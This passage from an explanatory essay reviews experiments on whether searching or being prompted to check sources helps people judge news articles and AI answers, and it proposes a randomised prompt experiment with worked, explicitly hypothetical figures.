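| 4 | Before and after, Covid-19 articles | 386 | +6.7 points | +3.0 points* |
| 5 | Random groups, search required | 1,072 | +10.7 points | +15 points |

*Not statistically significant.

In all five studies, people believed more false articles after searching or being encouraged to search. In the two randomised studies, they also believed more true articles, and this increase was slightly larger. Searching seems to have made people more willing to believe what they read, but not much better at telling true articles from false ones. A study of only true articles would have made checking look very effective.

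The 5.7 points in study 1 are the effect of the encouragement, and people who ignored it will have made that effect smaller. In study 5, participants had to search to receive full payment, and a browser plug-in recorded whether they did. Aslett and colleagues suspect that this is why the effect was larger in study 5.

Participants can also take a request to search as a hint that an article is false, which would violate the exclusion restriction. But such a hint should lower belief in the article, so it can't explain why belief rose.

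The search results people saw are a more likely explanation. In study 5, 38% of people who searched for information about a false article saw at least one unreliable news site among Google's top results, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites, but not among those who saw only very reliable ones.

The researchers stress that this comparison isn't causal, because people's own search terms influenced their results. About 9% of searches repeated the article's headline or web address. For false articles, 77% of these searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Among searches containing "famine", 63% of those that also included "engineered" returned an unreliable site, while none of the others did. Someone who copies an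 AI's wording into a search engine could also get unreliable sites, especially if the AI took its error from one.

Searches can also correct false beliefs. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, Kobayashi, Taka and Suzuki (2021) studied belief in the false claim that Korean residents make up more than 20% of welfare recipients in Japan, when the true figure was about 1.7%. A random half of participants spent five to ten minutes searching for evidence about this claim, while the rest searched for evidence about an unrelated claim about online shopping. Belief in the welfare claim was 25.6% in the first group and 37.9% in the second.

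Because both groups spent time searching, the difference can't come from the effort of searching in general. About half of the 1,032 people assigned to a group didn't finish, but those who did had similar characteristics across groups. The study tested only one claim, which was false, so it can't show whether searching made people more discerning or just more doubtful.

In *Online search is more likely to lead youth to validate true news*, Bouleimen, Luceri and colleagues (2024) invited 261 students to search for information about six news items. Unlike these experiments, the study had no randomised comparison group. On average, 39% of the students searched for a given item. Among those who searched, the share who correctly rated true items as likely rose from about 19% to 88%, while ratings of false items didn't change significantly. The students who searched may have been more curious or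 more doubtful than those who didn't, so searching might not have changed the others' ratings in the same way.

The quality of the evidence also affects how well people check AI answers. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to verify details that an AI had apparently extracted from articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups that could check the details against the full article, three passages from it or an explanation by a language model. People with the passages judged the details faster than people with the full article, and about as accurately. Those with the model's explanation accepted more of the details and caught fewer errors.

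This was a demanding test because the researchers had told the model to justify every detail, including the wrong ones. It still shows that the effect of encouraging people to check depends on what they check against. A prompt may raise RSR if it sends people to a reliable document, but could lower it if it sends them to a second AI that justifies the first one's error.

### A prompt to open sources that everyone can see

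Experiments with AI answers have mostly randomised what people see rather than whether anyone asks them to check. In the experiment by Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, for example, all 208 participants could open two evidence documents for each claim, and they used the documents less when the AI also explained its answer. The randomly assigned explanations changed how much people checked, but they also gave people reasons to accept or reject the answer. Dividing the explanations' effect on reliance by their effect on checking would wrongly attribute the effect of those reasons to checking.

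Many other studies can't provide a ratio because they didn't measure verification. *AI Chatbot Warnings May Not Stop Hallucinations, Researchers Say*, TechRepublic's report on the review by Blanchard and colleagues, notes that researchers more often treated verification as a goal than measured it.

The personnel-selection experiment by Kupfer and colleagues came closer, because everyone could open the applicants' profiles and a random group was asked to check them. The ratio was 0.04 more correct choices per extra detailed page for the first job and 0.01 fewer for the second, and neither effect on choices was significant. But the warning that came with the request may have affected people's choices even if they opened nothing.

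A better experiment would show everyone the same source links on every trial. Participants would give an initial answer and then see the AI's advice with the links. On a random half of trials, a message would ask them to open at least one source before giving a final answer. Because the message comes after the initial answer, it can't change whether the current trial counts towards RSR or RAIR. Participants would have no missing links to react to, and any credibility the links lend to the advice would be the same with and without the message.

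Suppose such an experiment gave these results:

| | No prompt | Prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a source | 25% | 55% | 30 points |
| RSR | 45% | 51% | 6 points |
| RAIR | 65% | 68% | 3 points |

If people opened sources equally often on both kinds of trial, opening a source raised RSR by 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20 points and RAIR by 3 ÷ 0.30 = 10 points on the trials where people opened one because of the prompt. If the prompt had only made people suspicious, RSR would have risen and RAIR would have fallen.

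The exclusion restriction could still fail. People may take the message as a sign that the AI is wrong, so the researcher should tell them that a computer chooses the trials at random and prompts them equally often whether the AI is right or wrong. The message may also make people think harder without opening anything, so the researcher could show a message of the same length on the other half of the trials, such as a request to read the question again. The unrelated search in Kobayashi and colleagues' study served a similar purpose.

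Even a neutral message could lead people who would have opened one source anyway to read it more carefully or open two more. Their answers might improve without any change in the share who opened a source, and the ratio would include that improvement in the estimated effect for people who opened one only because of the prompt. Researchers could at least detect the problem by logging every page opened and the time spent on it. They could also look at people who never open a source, whether prompted or not. If the message changes these people's answers, it must do so in some way other than getting them to open a source.

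A prompt to check may also lead some people to check less, because they react against being told what to do. Adding links can't reduce clicking, since no one can click a missing link. Suppose a prompt leads people to open a source they would otherwise have skipped on 40% of trials, and to skip one they would otherwise have opened on another 10%. If opening a source adds 10 points to RSR on the first set of trials and 30 points on the second, the prompt raises RSR by only 0.40 × 10 − 0.10 × 30 = 1 point. Because the prompt raises the share of trials with an opened source by 30 percentage points overall, the ratio is 1 ÷ 0.30, or about 3 points, although opening a source adds at least 10 points on all of these trials.

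A person who has opened several sources when prompted may keep doing so on unprompted trials, which would shrink the difference in checking between the two kinds of trial. Researchers can avoid this by assigning each person to receive prompts on every trial or on none, provided that they collect all the initial answers beforehand.

The main practical drawback is the sample size required. To have an 80% chance of detecting the six-point difference in RSR, a researcher would need about 1,100 qualifying trials with the prompt and 1,100 without it. If each person contributed four such trials and all the trials were independent, that would take about 540 people. Detecting a 20-point difference between a group in which everyone opened a source and one in which no one did would take only about 90 trials per group.

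The result would also leave out many users. Yazan and colleagues found that some participants always checked and others never did. A mild prompt might not affect either group, so the ratio would describe only people who sometimes check. A stronger prompt could get more of the people who never check to open a source, but they might do so only to satisfy the request and learn little from it.
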